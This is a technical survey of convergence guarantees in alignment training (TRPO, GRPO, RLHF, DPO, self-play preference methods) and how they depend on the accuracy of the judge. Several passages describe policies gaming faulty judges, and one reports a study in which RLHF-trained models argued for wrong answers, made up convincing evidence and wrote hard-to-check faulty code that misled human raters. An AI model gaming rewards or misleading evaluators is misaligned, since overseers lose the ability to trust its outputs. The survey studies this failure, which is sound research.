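# Convergence guarantees in AI alignment and the judge accuracy they assume

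## What these guarantees promise, and what they assume about the judge

In AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, a convergence guarantee is a theorem that a model will approach a stated target, often at a stated speed, if developers repeat a certain training step. Many papers prove a weaker property, monotonic improvement, which means that no step lowers a stated score. Such theorems are attractive because nobody can read every answer a trained model might give. The score usually comes from a judge, which may be a human rater, a checking program or another model that marks the answers during training. The theorem applies to the judge's marks, and whether it also applies to the quality of the answers depends on how the judge errs.

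### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The policy produces answers, the judge scores them, and an update rule makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with the updated policy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common update rule for training models on mathematics and code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes how it works and notes that it amplifies whatever the checker accepts. The policy gives several answers to one prompt, and a program acting as the judge scores each 0 or 1. The rule then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the policy answers 408, 408.0, 398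 and 418. A correct judge scores these 1, 1, 0, 0, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. A judge that only compares strings of characters scores them 1, 0, 0, 0. Now "408" gets about +1.7 and the other three get about −0.6, so the update pushes "408.0" down as much as the wrong answers. If the judge accepted 398, the update would push 398 up.

Two averages therefore matter in any such loop: the average score from the judge, and the average ground truth, meaning how often the answers are correct or good. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) write them as separate functions, a proxy reward used in training and a ground-truth reward that is not. They also state the premise of this approach, that raising a good proxy should raise the ground truth too.

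### Where "monotonic improvement" comes from

The idea predates language-model training. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the then-standard methods could fail to improve a policy efficiently or even make it worse. They wanted a performance measure "guaranteed to improve at every step". Their method, conservative policy iteration, finds a candidate policy that picks better actions on average and mixes a small share of it into the old policy. They proved that, with high probability, every such update raises the measure and the procedure stops after at most 72R²/ε² rounds, where R is the largest possible reward and ε is the error allowed in finding better actions. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 7,200 rounds.

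The reward that rises is an average over starting situations that the designer picks. Kakade and Langford concede that an update cannot in general also improve the measure the designer ultimately cares about.

The word "monotonic" arrives with Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, who extended the bound from mixtures to any pair of policies. In simplified notation it reads:

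η(new) ≥ L(new) − C · D(old, new)

Here η is the policy's expected total reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. L estimates η(new) from the situations that the old policy visits. D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. C is the constant 4aγ/(1−γ)², where a is the largest amount by which a single action can do better or worse than the old policy's average.

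If the new policy equals the old one, D is zero and the right-hand side equals η(old). The maximum of the right-hand side is therefore at least η(old). By the inequality, the policy that reaches this maximum has a real η at least as high, so it is no worse than the old policy.

Every term in this argument comes from the reward function, which Schulman and colleagues take as given, along with the states and actions. The proof does not require the reward function to measure anything worthwhile. In their experiments, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for forward speed plus a bonus for staying up, and they note that a policy could reach a certain score by balancing in place.

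In an extreme case, a prompt has two possible answers, and the judge gives the right one 0 and the wrong one 1. The policy starts by choosing each answer half the time. Training might then raise the judge's average score from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 to 1, which is monotonic improvement, while the share of right answers falls from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.1 to 0. Shang and colleagues give an equivalent result for an idealized version of gradient training with infinitely small steps. The average proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, so it never falls, however inaccurate the proxy is.

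Schulman and colleagues write of improving the "true objective". *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) restates the result for language-model agents as monotonic improvement "in the true return". In both, "true" distinguishes η from its estimate L and does not imply that the reward is sound.

Even for the reward supplied, the classical bound is weak at the scale of language models. With γ = 0.99 and a = 1, the constant C is 39,600, which permits only tiny steps. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the average divergence. Their theory also leaves out errors in estimating the advantages of actions. The problem is worse for language models because the correctness of an answer often becomes clear only at its end, so trainers cannot sensibly discount later words. Without discounting, γ = 1, and *Fibration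 Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the permitted step then shrinks to zero.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers answers of finite length instead. For 4,096 tokens (word fragments), a divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token and a maximum reward of 1, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677. The paper's tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 with a second measure of divergence. Both figures still exceed the whole range of the reward, so a useful guarantee seems to need policies closer together than in this example.

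*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still cites the bound as a "formal monotonic improvement guarantee". The repairs all concern the gap between L and η. They don't reduce the gap between η and ground truth, which depends on the judge's accuracy.

### How a judge can be wrong

For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, the true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 54 of those and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 20%. The difference, 0.7, is Youden's index. Its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is 86%. If only 10 of the 100 answers were correct, the same rates would give an accuracy of 81%.

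Error rates alone don't describe the pattern of a judge's mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on the prompt and on what the answer contains.

- Random error: a judge gets each verdict wrong with a chance of 20%, independently every time. The majority of five verdicts is then wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 25 less than 0.1%.
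- Systematic error: a judge accepts any wrong answer that opens with "Certainly", and 2% of wrong answers do. Asking it 25 times changes nothing, and its false positive rate climbs from 2% to 100% if the policy learns to open every answer that way.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of this split for reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to score answers. If developers train a policy optimally on the average of n reward models drawn independently from a family, its ground-truth reward approaches that of a policy trained on the family's mean score, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. Averaging more models therefore solves the problem if that mean is correct, but brings training closer to any mistake the models share. Shared mistakes are likely because developers often build reward models from the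 same base model.

Random error is easier to study, and researchers have studied it more. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of the tests that score generated programs, points out that earlier work found training could tolerate judge error, but modelled that error as random corruption, while real checkers have persistent errors on particular tasks. On the theoretical side, Gupta and Joshi say the field's largest gap is the lack of an analysis of errors that a policy can exploit.

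Guarantees also differ in whether they assume a limit on the judge's average error or a uniform error bound. The average weights each error by how often the policy produces that answer, usually before training. A uniform bound limits the error on every possible answer, however rare. Suppose a judge is exact on 999 in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers, all of which score below 1, but gives the remaining answer a score of 1 when its true value is 0. Its average error is 0.001. Yet if developers draw 5,000 answers and keep the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a worthless answer is over 99%. Under a uniform bound of 0.001, the answer they keep would be at most 0.002 worse than the best one drawn.

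*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on the loss from this kind of selection. For any selection algorithm, there are problems on which it loses at least a quarter of √(C × E). E is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers. C, the coverage coefficient, grows as the target policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely gives. Even with E = 0.0001, the loss is 0.025 for C = 100 and 0.25 for C = 10,000. A low average error is therefore most useful for policies close to the starting policy, but training is meant to move the policy away from it.

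A guarantee may not need a uniform bound on the judge's error. Shang and colleagues show that errors on answers the starting policy almost never gives can leave training almost unchanged, though their result requires those answers to be exponentially rarer the longer training runs. Some errors even help, because a judge that underrates a mediocre answer can stop the policy from settling on it.

Whether a theorem applies also depends on how it measures the judge's error, so a figure such as "95% accurate" is not enough to tell. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, observe that multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a positive constant changes its squared error but not its rankings. They also show that ranking typical pairs of answers almost perfectly does not guarantee a high average reward.

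### Three ways to treat the judge

Some papers define the truth as whatever the judge prefers, so the judge cannot be wrong. Methods that train a model in self-play towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player gains by changing, typically do this. They assume a preference oracle, an idealized judge that returns the probability that one answer is preferred to another. This approach can be reasonable. Sriraman and Block ask in what sense a true numerical reward exists when the only evidence is comparisons. That seems a fair question about the tone of a poem, but it is much less persuasive about a mathematical proof, which can be invalid even if every rater likes it.

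Other papers assume that the judge is correct, or correct up to random noise that averages out. The guarantee then extends to ground truth, but only if the assumption holds. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite PRIME, a training method whose developers call exact matching against a reference answer unhackable. They also record a less strict checker of mathematical answers, which accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

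A third group of papers includes the judge's error as a term in the bound, so a worse judge yields a weaker guarantee. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do this for training with a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model. They show that the ground-truth reward lost by training on a faulty reward model is at most a constant times the spread of the ground-truth reward times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers. The constant depends on β, the strength of the penalty. For scores between −1 and 1, their worst-case formula gives about 7.4 at β = 1 and about 4.9 billion at β = 0.1. No real loss could be that large, so a bound can account for the judge's error and still be far too loose to be reassuring.

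We can distinguish these cases by asking four questions about each method below. What does the theorem prove, and about which score? What does it assume about the judge? Has anyone measured whether real judges meet that assumption? How does training fail when judges don't meet it?

Measuring the judge's accuracy is often the weak point. According to Gupta and Joshi, almost every published error rate for checkers comes from a fixed set of outputs, but during training the judge scores a policy's outputs as they keep changing. They recommend that papers report the judge's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and a trusted score alongside the one used for training.

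## Reward models and direct preference optimization

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's comparisons of a language model's answers in advance, fit a reward model to them and use the reward model's scores to train the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Most theorems about the two methods assume that people's choices reflect a true score for each answer, apart from random noise. Measurements of reward models and raters fit that assumption poorly.

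### From comparisons to scores

A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater. A lead of 1 raises a response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. To fit a reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the formula makes the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible.

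The formula rules out circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The next section covers judges with such preferences. Consistent mistakes are still compatible with the formula. If raters always lean towards confident answers, their choices can fit it perfectly, because the hidden scores can include a bonus for confidence.

### The policy that RLHF aims for

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average score after a KL penalty. For a single prompt, the objective is:

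J(π) = (average of r(y) over answers y from π) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, recall from earlier work, the best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is the best policy, solve the equation for the score, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into:

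J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, and the judge scores A as 1 and B as 0. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, A's weight is 0.2 × e², or 1.48, against 0.8 for B, so the best policy gives A 65% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A 99.98% of the time, because a weaker penalty makes the policy depend more on the judge's scores.

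### How DPO avoids the reward model

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. RLHF approaches π* by reinforcement learning instead. Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter route. Bradley–Terry depends only on score differences, and Z cancels out of those:

r(A) − r(B) = β · [log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π*(B)/π_ref(B))]

DPO replaces π* on the right-hand side with the policy being trained and treats the result as that policy's implied score difference. It then adjusts the policy directly to make the raters' choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example with β = 0.5, raters prefer A 73% of the time, so the DPO loss is lowest when the implied difference is 1. This happens when the policy gives A 65% of the time, the same as in RLHF.

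Each DPO update raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The update is larger for pairs that the policy's implied scores put in the wrong order, and without this weighting the model could degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a policy's implied scores can represent any set of Bradley–Terry scores, up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO loses no generality. DPO still depends on a judge, because the raters' choices determine which policy is best.

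### What the guarantees require

Reward modeling and direct preference optimization share an optimum in theory. Whether training gets near that optimum, and whether the optimum is a good policy, depends on further conditions, including coverage and realizability. Coverage means that the training data include prompts like those the finished policy will receive or answers like those it will give. Realizability means that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true scores or the best policy.

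*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far a policy trained on n prompts falls short of the best policy. The bound shrinks as n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the training prompts cover the feature space increasingly well as n grows. Training for a limited number of steps T adds a term to the bound. This term is of order T^(−1/4) with exact gradients and T^(−1/8) with gradients estimated from samples, so halving it in the second case takes 256 times as many steps.

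Li and colleagues assume a perfect judge in this theorem. Training uses the ground-truth rewards, whereas ordinary RLHF would use a model fitted to comparisons. Their rate therefore reflects the effect of having too few prompts but not the effect of a bad judge.

Earlier theory started from comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues on rewards that are weighted sums of features. The estimated scores converge to the true ones, yet a policy trained on the plain estimates can still fail. A policy trained on pessimistic estimates, which lower the scores of answers for which there is little data, succeeds if coverage is good enough.

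Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider the case without realizability, where the reward model cannot match people's scores exactly. Its best fit to the starting policy's answers is then generally not its best fit to a later policy's answers, so RLHF may miss the best policy however many comparisons and training steps it uses.

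One remedy is to refit the reward model as training proceeds, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to produce. On summarization and chatbot tasks, this beat both standard RLHF and DPO. However, the error bound grows with the largest weight. If the policy has become ten times more likely to give each answer in a pair, that pair's weight is 100, and keeping the bound's sampling term the same requires 10,000 times as many comparisons. The method also reuses the original labels, so it cannot correct mistakes the raters made consistently.

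*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a further weakness of DPO to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one 99% of the time, the good answer's true score is 0.3 higher, and β is 0.1. The score difference multiplies the good answer's odds by e³, about 20, which raises its probability to only 17%. The RLHF optimum therefore still gives the bad answer five times out of six, even though the judge made no mistake. For the optimum to favor the good answer, that answer's odds under the reference model must be better than 1 to 20.

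Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if every pair in the data meets such a condition, which seems too strong. The equation behind DPO holds whether or not the condition does, so with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels the DPO loss is also lowest at 17%. The condition determines when the shared optimum agrees with the raters. With a limited set of labels, the two methods can give different results. The DPO loss may fall while the policy still gives the rejected answer more often, and the updates weaken as the loss falls. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that DPO's implied scores can diverge to infinity, leaving even preferred answers with almost no probability.

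### Errors that speed training up

The optimum also doesn't describe the path training takes towards it. Shang and colleagues, who found that some reward errors help (see the previous section), analyse that path for a simple policy with one prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest version, an answer's logit (the raw number from which its probability is computed) rises at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average.

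Suppose an excellent answer scores 1 and has a 1% probability, a mediocre one scores 0.6 and has a 30% probability, and the rest score 0. The average score is 0.19, so the mediocre answer's logit rises at 0.30 × 0.41, or about 0.12, while the excellent answer's rises at 0.01 × 0.81, or about 0.008. Training therefore quickly shifts probability towards the mediocre answer and can stall there for an arbitrarily long time. If the judge wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, that answer's logit starts to fall and the excellent answer's rises slightly faster.

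This kind of error speeds up training only when the mediocre answer starts out more likely than the best one. Overrating a poor answer can slow training, even when the error is too small to make that answer the judge's top-rated one.

### Random flips and systematic overscores

Random mistakes by raters do limited damage. If a rater would prefer A with probability p but records the wrong choice at a rate e, the recorded preference for A is:

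(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If judges flip each label with probability e = 0.2, an 80% preference appears in the data as 68%. As long as e is below one half, the better answer still wins most comparisons, so the ranking stays the same, but the implied score difference shrinks, in this case from 1.39 to 0.75. The policy therefore moves less for a given β, and developers need roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times here, to detect the same preference as reliably.

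Experiments by Aouad and colleagues are consistent with this. The researchers drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The relation between the amount of data and the quality of the result kept the same form, but the fit was slightly looser. However, this noise was milder than flipping 33.6% of labels uniformly at random, because Bradley–Terry noise mostly affects pairs that are nearly tied.

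A systematic overscore works differently, because the formula for π* puts it in an exponent. Suppose a judge scores one answer 0.5 too high. With β = 0.1, that multiplies the answer's odds by e⁵, about 148. If all other scores are equal and the answer starts with a 0.5% share, its share rises to about 43%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with a 0.5 lead wins only 62% of comparisons, so a mild but consistent bias among raters is enough to produce this overscore. Collecting more labels with the same bias makes the reward model estimate the biased score more precisely.

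If the judge's error were at most u on every answer, its errors could change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(2u/β). For a penalty weight of β = 0.1, that factor is about 2.7 when u = 0.05 and 148 when u = 0.25. A weaker penalty therefore requires a more accurate judge to keep the same bound.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Training a reward model controls its average error, but Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that this can leave the policy's regret high. Regret is the gap between the true reward of the trained policy and that of the best policy. For a given distribution of training data, a small enough average error ensures low regret. But for any fixed average error above zero, a reward model with that average error can still produce a high-regret policy under some realistic data distributions.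 Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist with the kind of penalties RLHF uses.

This happens in a variation on the last example, where the favoured answer is truly 0.5 worse than the rest but the judge scores it 0.5 better, an error of 1. That answer makes up 0.5% of the starting policy's answers, so the judge's average error on them is only 0.005. Training at β = 0.1 still raises the favoured answer's share to 43%, which raises the judge's average score by about 0.21 and lowers the true average by the same amount.

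Making the answer rarer reduces the average error without removing the danger. If the answer starts at one in a million, the average error is 0.000001, but the answer's share still climbs to about 95% at β = 0.03. It would stay negligible at β = 0.1. Whether a given average error is acceptable depends on how strong the penalty is and where in the data the error lies.

### Overoptimization and the amount of data

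The result is overoptimization, in which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In the classic 2022 study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimized policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and then declined. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes similar declines at high divergence for DPO and related methods, although these methods have no separate reward model to exploit.

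Gao and colleagues did not find a clear law for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model, true scores follow a bell curve with spread σ, and the policy's average gain is at most:

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The bound has two parts. First, keeping a policy within K of its starting point limits how selective it can be. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest, while the best of 2M draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as M grows. The limit holds however developers use the comparisons, and it implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

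A test of the law used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true scores. The judges had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Each judge then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak true score closely followed √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when labels were noiseless. √(log M) increased by only 40% over this 500-fold range of M.

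Both the theorem and the experiment assume that labels are truthful or randomly noisy, so the law describes the best case. A consistent bias among raters would add a loss that more comparisons would not reduce. The experiment also took its "true" scores from another reward model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### How accurate reward models are

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 judges on 1,865 prompts. In most of its domains, a judge must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best reward model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers, but 77.6% in mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Leading models score at least 20 points lower than they did on the first RewardBench.

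Researchers still used the benchmark in September 2026, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Recent gains can be small. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrains a reward model on the current policy's answers, using the reward model's own scores as labels. This raised its average accuracy over six benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the policies it trained also improved. Because the method uses no outside labels, it has no obvious way to find a mistake that the reward model makes confidently.

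Another test, RM-Bench, separates easy pairs from hard ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects published scores on it, with averages from 64.7% to 96.0%. One reward model with 27 billion parameters gets 88.9% of the easy pairs right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. Random error cannot push a judge below chance on a whole class of pairs, so something in those answers must mislead it. The best model in the comparison scores 93.5% on the same hard pairs, so this weakness is not inherent in reward models.

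High accuracy does not reliably predict good training results, either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse policies after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate well with best-of-N performance, but that reinforcement learning results can drop sharply unless the reward model and the policy come from the same base model. Shang and colleagues built accuracy measures that count only harmful mistakes. These usually predicted training results better, but the correlation could still be weak. None of these benchmarks measures the largest error across all the answers a policy might find, which a uniform bound requires.

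### How reliable the raters are

Reward models learn from people, so a judge trained this way also learns the mistakes that people share. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had students with Python experience decide whether programs were correct. Raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with actual correctness. If raters' mistakes were independent once correctness is known, the correlation between raters would be about 0.24, the square of 0.49. The raters evidently agreed for reasons other than being right, which points to systematic error.

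Some shared errors come from what raters believe about the model. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safe one. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, and training on that preference may send an imperfect driver off the cliff. In a study with human participants, they changed people's preferences by priming them with different beliefs about the system's abilities. They also give a bound on the loss in the trained policy in terms of the gap between the rater's belief and the ideal belief. Adding raters would not close that gap if they all held the same belief.

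Wen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether RLHF makes people worse at judging the resulting model. They trained small language models (about 7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In the first task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. During training, the judge was either a general reward model built from public chatbot comparisons or one trained for this task. In the second, the model wrote programs, and the judge accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how the raters worked.

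The experimenters then recruited 35 people to rate answers to the questions and 10 students to rate the programs. Each task used 250 problems, and raters had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The false positive rates below cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Judge used in training | Human approval | Human error rate | False positive rate |
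|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the judge was the cause.

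Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage each question was about. The policy received only the passage's opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Neither could have learned much about correctness, so training could reward little besides a persuasive style.

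Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, question answering with a general reward model. With the full passages, a newer model and some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score rose with it. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming task, where about a third of the prompts had also been cut short.

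The false positive rates still measure how often people accepted those models' wrong outputs. But for the question task, they seem to describe RLHF with a judge that could not check the answers, and a judge with access to the passage may well avoid most of the effect. The programming result is harder to dismiss because its judge ran the programs and still accepted wrong ones that passed two easy tests.

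## Self-play against a preference judge

A Bradley–Terry score cannot represent circular preferences, so some training methods instead use a judge that compares two answers directly. The policy trains against answers from its own current or earlier versions. The theorems about these methods guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs come from the judge's preferences.

### From scores to a game

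Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a group's preferences can be circular even if no member's are. One of their examples, with numbers filled in, has three answers. Of the people asked, 30% always prefer B to A, another 35% always prefer A to C, and the remaining 35% always prefer C to B. Each group chooses at random within the other two pairs. B then beats A 65% of the time, while A beats C and C beats B 67.5% of the time each. The best-fitting hidden score puts A slightly ahead, so a policy that maximizes it gives only A, even though people usually prefer B to A.

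Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the score with a game. Each of two players chooses a policy, and the judge compares one answer from each. A player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Since both players also have the same options, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. In the example, that policy gives A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. Every answer wins exactly half the time against this mixture.

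*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) notes that social choice theorists have known this solution since the 1960s as a maximal lottery. It also shows that the guarantee can be modest. If 51% of users prefer one answer to all others, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, so drawing more samples doesn't help the other 49%. When users pick their favorite of k samples, Cai and Zheng show that a policy trained for that purpose can guarantee a win rate of k/(k+1), or 80% with four samples, while the NLHF policy may guarantee barely more than 50%.

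Dropping the score may also gain little in practice. Munos and colleagues found that a judge that compares pairs of summaries agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

### How SPPO updates the policy

Two groups independently proposed self-play methods for this game in 2024. Swamy and colleagues called theirs SPO, and used an answer's win rate as the reward in standard reinforcement learning, which they tested on robotic and game tasks. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, designed SPPO for language models. Both methods build on an older rule called multiplicative weights:

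π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z

P(y ≻ π_t) is answer y's win rate against the current policy according to the judge. The step size η controls how strongly win rates change the policy, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a policy gives answers G, F and X with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The judge prefers G to F with probability 0.8, and prefers X to either of them with probability 0.6. Identical answers tie at 0.5. G's win rate against the current policy is 0.49 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.4, which is 0.645. The same calculation gives 0.351 for F and 0.598 for X. With η = 1, the update multiplies the three probabilities by 1.91, 1.42 and 1.82, then divides them by Z = 1.67. The new policy gives G 56.0% of the time, F 41.8% and X 2.2%.

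A language model has too many possible answers for this calculation, so SPPO approximates it:

1. The current policy writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The judge compares the answers in pairs, and each answer's average result becomes its estimated win rate.
3. SPPO replaces log Z with η/2, which is close to correct if the judge's verdicts resemble coin flips. In the example, log Z is 0.51 and η/2 is 0.5.
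4. Training brings log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) as close as it can to η · (win rate − ½), using a squared-error loss. Answers that win more than half the time become more likely.
5. The new policy replaces the old one, and the next round starts with new prompts.

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues trained only on the highest- and lowest-rated of the five answers. Their loss sets a separate target for each answer, whereas DPO's depends only on the gap between the two.

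### Does the last policy converge, or only the average?

Theorists measure a policy's distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate against it exceeds one half. Wu and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the average of the T policies has a gap of order 1/√T, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. The proof requires a step size proportional to 1/√T and a model that can represent each update exactly.

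To use the average policy, a developer would have to store all T models and pick one at random for each answer. The last model alone may be far from equilibrium. In the circular example, when the policy mostly gives A, training makes B more likely, because B beats A. Training then favors C, which beats B, and then A again, which beats C. The last policy can keep cycling like this while the average converges.

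The SPPO experiments depart from the theorem in two ways. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds and evaluated the model from each round rather than the average. They also set η to 1,000, so an answer with a win rate of 0.6 has a target log-ratio of 100, which would multiply its probability by e¹⁰⁰. Brief training cannot reach such targets, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for steps of this size.

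Munos and colleagues had already proved that the last policy converges under a different update, Nash-MD. Each round first moves the current policy partway back towards the reference model, then applies the multiplicative rule with this blend as the opponent. The policy approaches the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, and after T rounds its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). The experiments used β = 0.008 and 10,000 training steps. Even if every step counted as a full round, the bound would be 12.5, which allows the trained policy to differ almost completely from the equilibrium.

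Later work improved the rates. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods by the number of rounds they need to reach a gap of δ. SPPO needs on the order of 1/δ² rounds for its average policy, while extragradient preference optimization (2025) needs on the order of 1/δ for its last policy. With δ = 0.01 and constants ignored, that is 10,000 rounds for SPPO and 100 for the extragradient method.

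Chen and colleagues prove an even faster rate for optimistic multiplicative weights, which uses the previous round's result to anticipate the next. After an initial phase, a bound on the last policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor each round, without a KL penalty. But the proof assumes an equilibrium that gives every possible answer some probability. Every answer, including gibberish, must then win exactly half the time against that equilibrium, which seems implausible for a language model. The proof also doesn't cover the G, F and X game, whose only equilibrium is X. They also cite a 2024 result that the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly under updates of this type, even with two possible answers. They tested their method on artificial preference tables for 10 and 100 answers.

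In November 2026, Cai and Zheng extended last-policy convergence to games in which both sides draw several answers. All these results treat the judge's preferences as given, so if the judge is wrong, a faster method reaches the wrong equilibrium sooner.

### How much judge error the equilibrium tolerates

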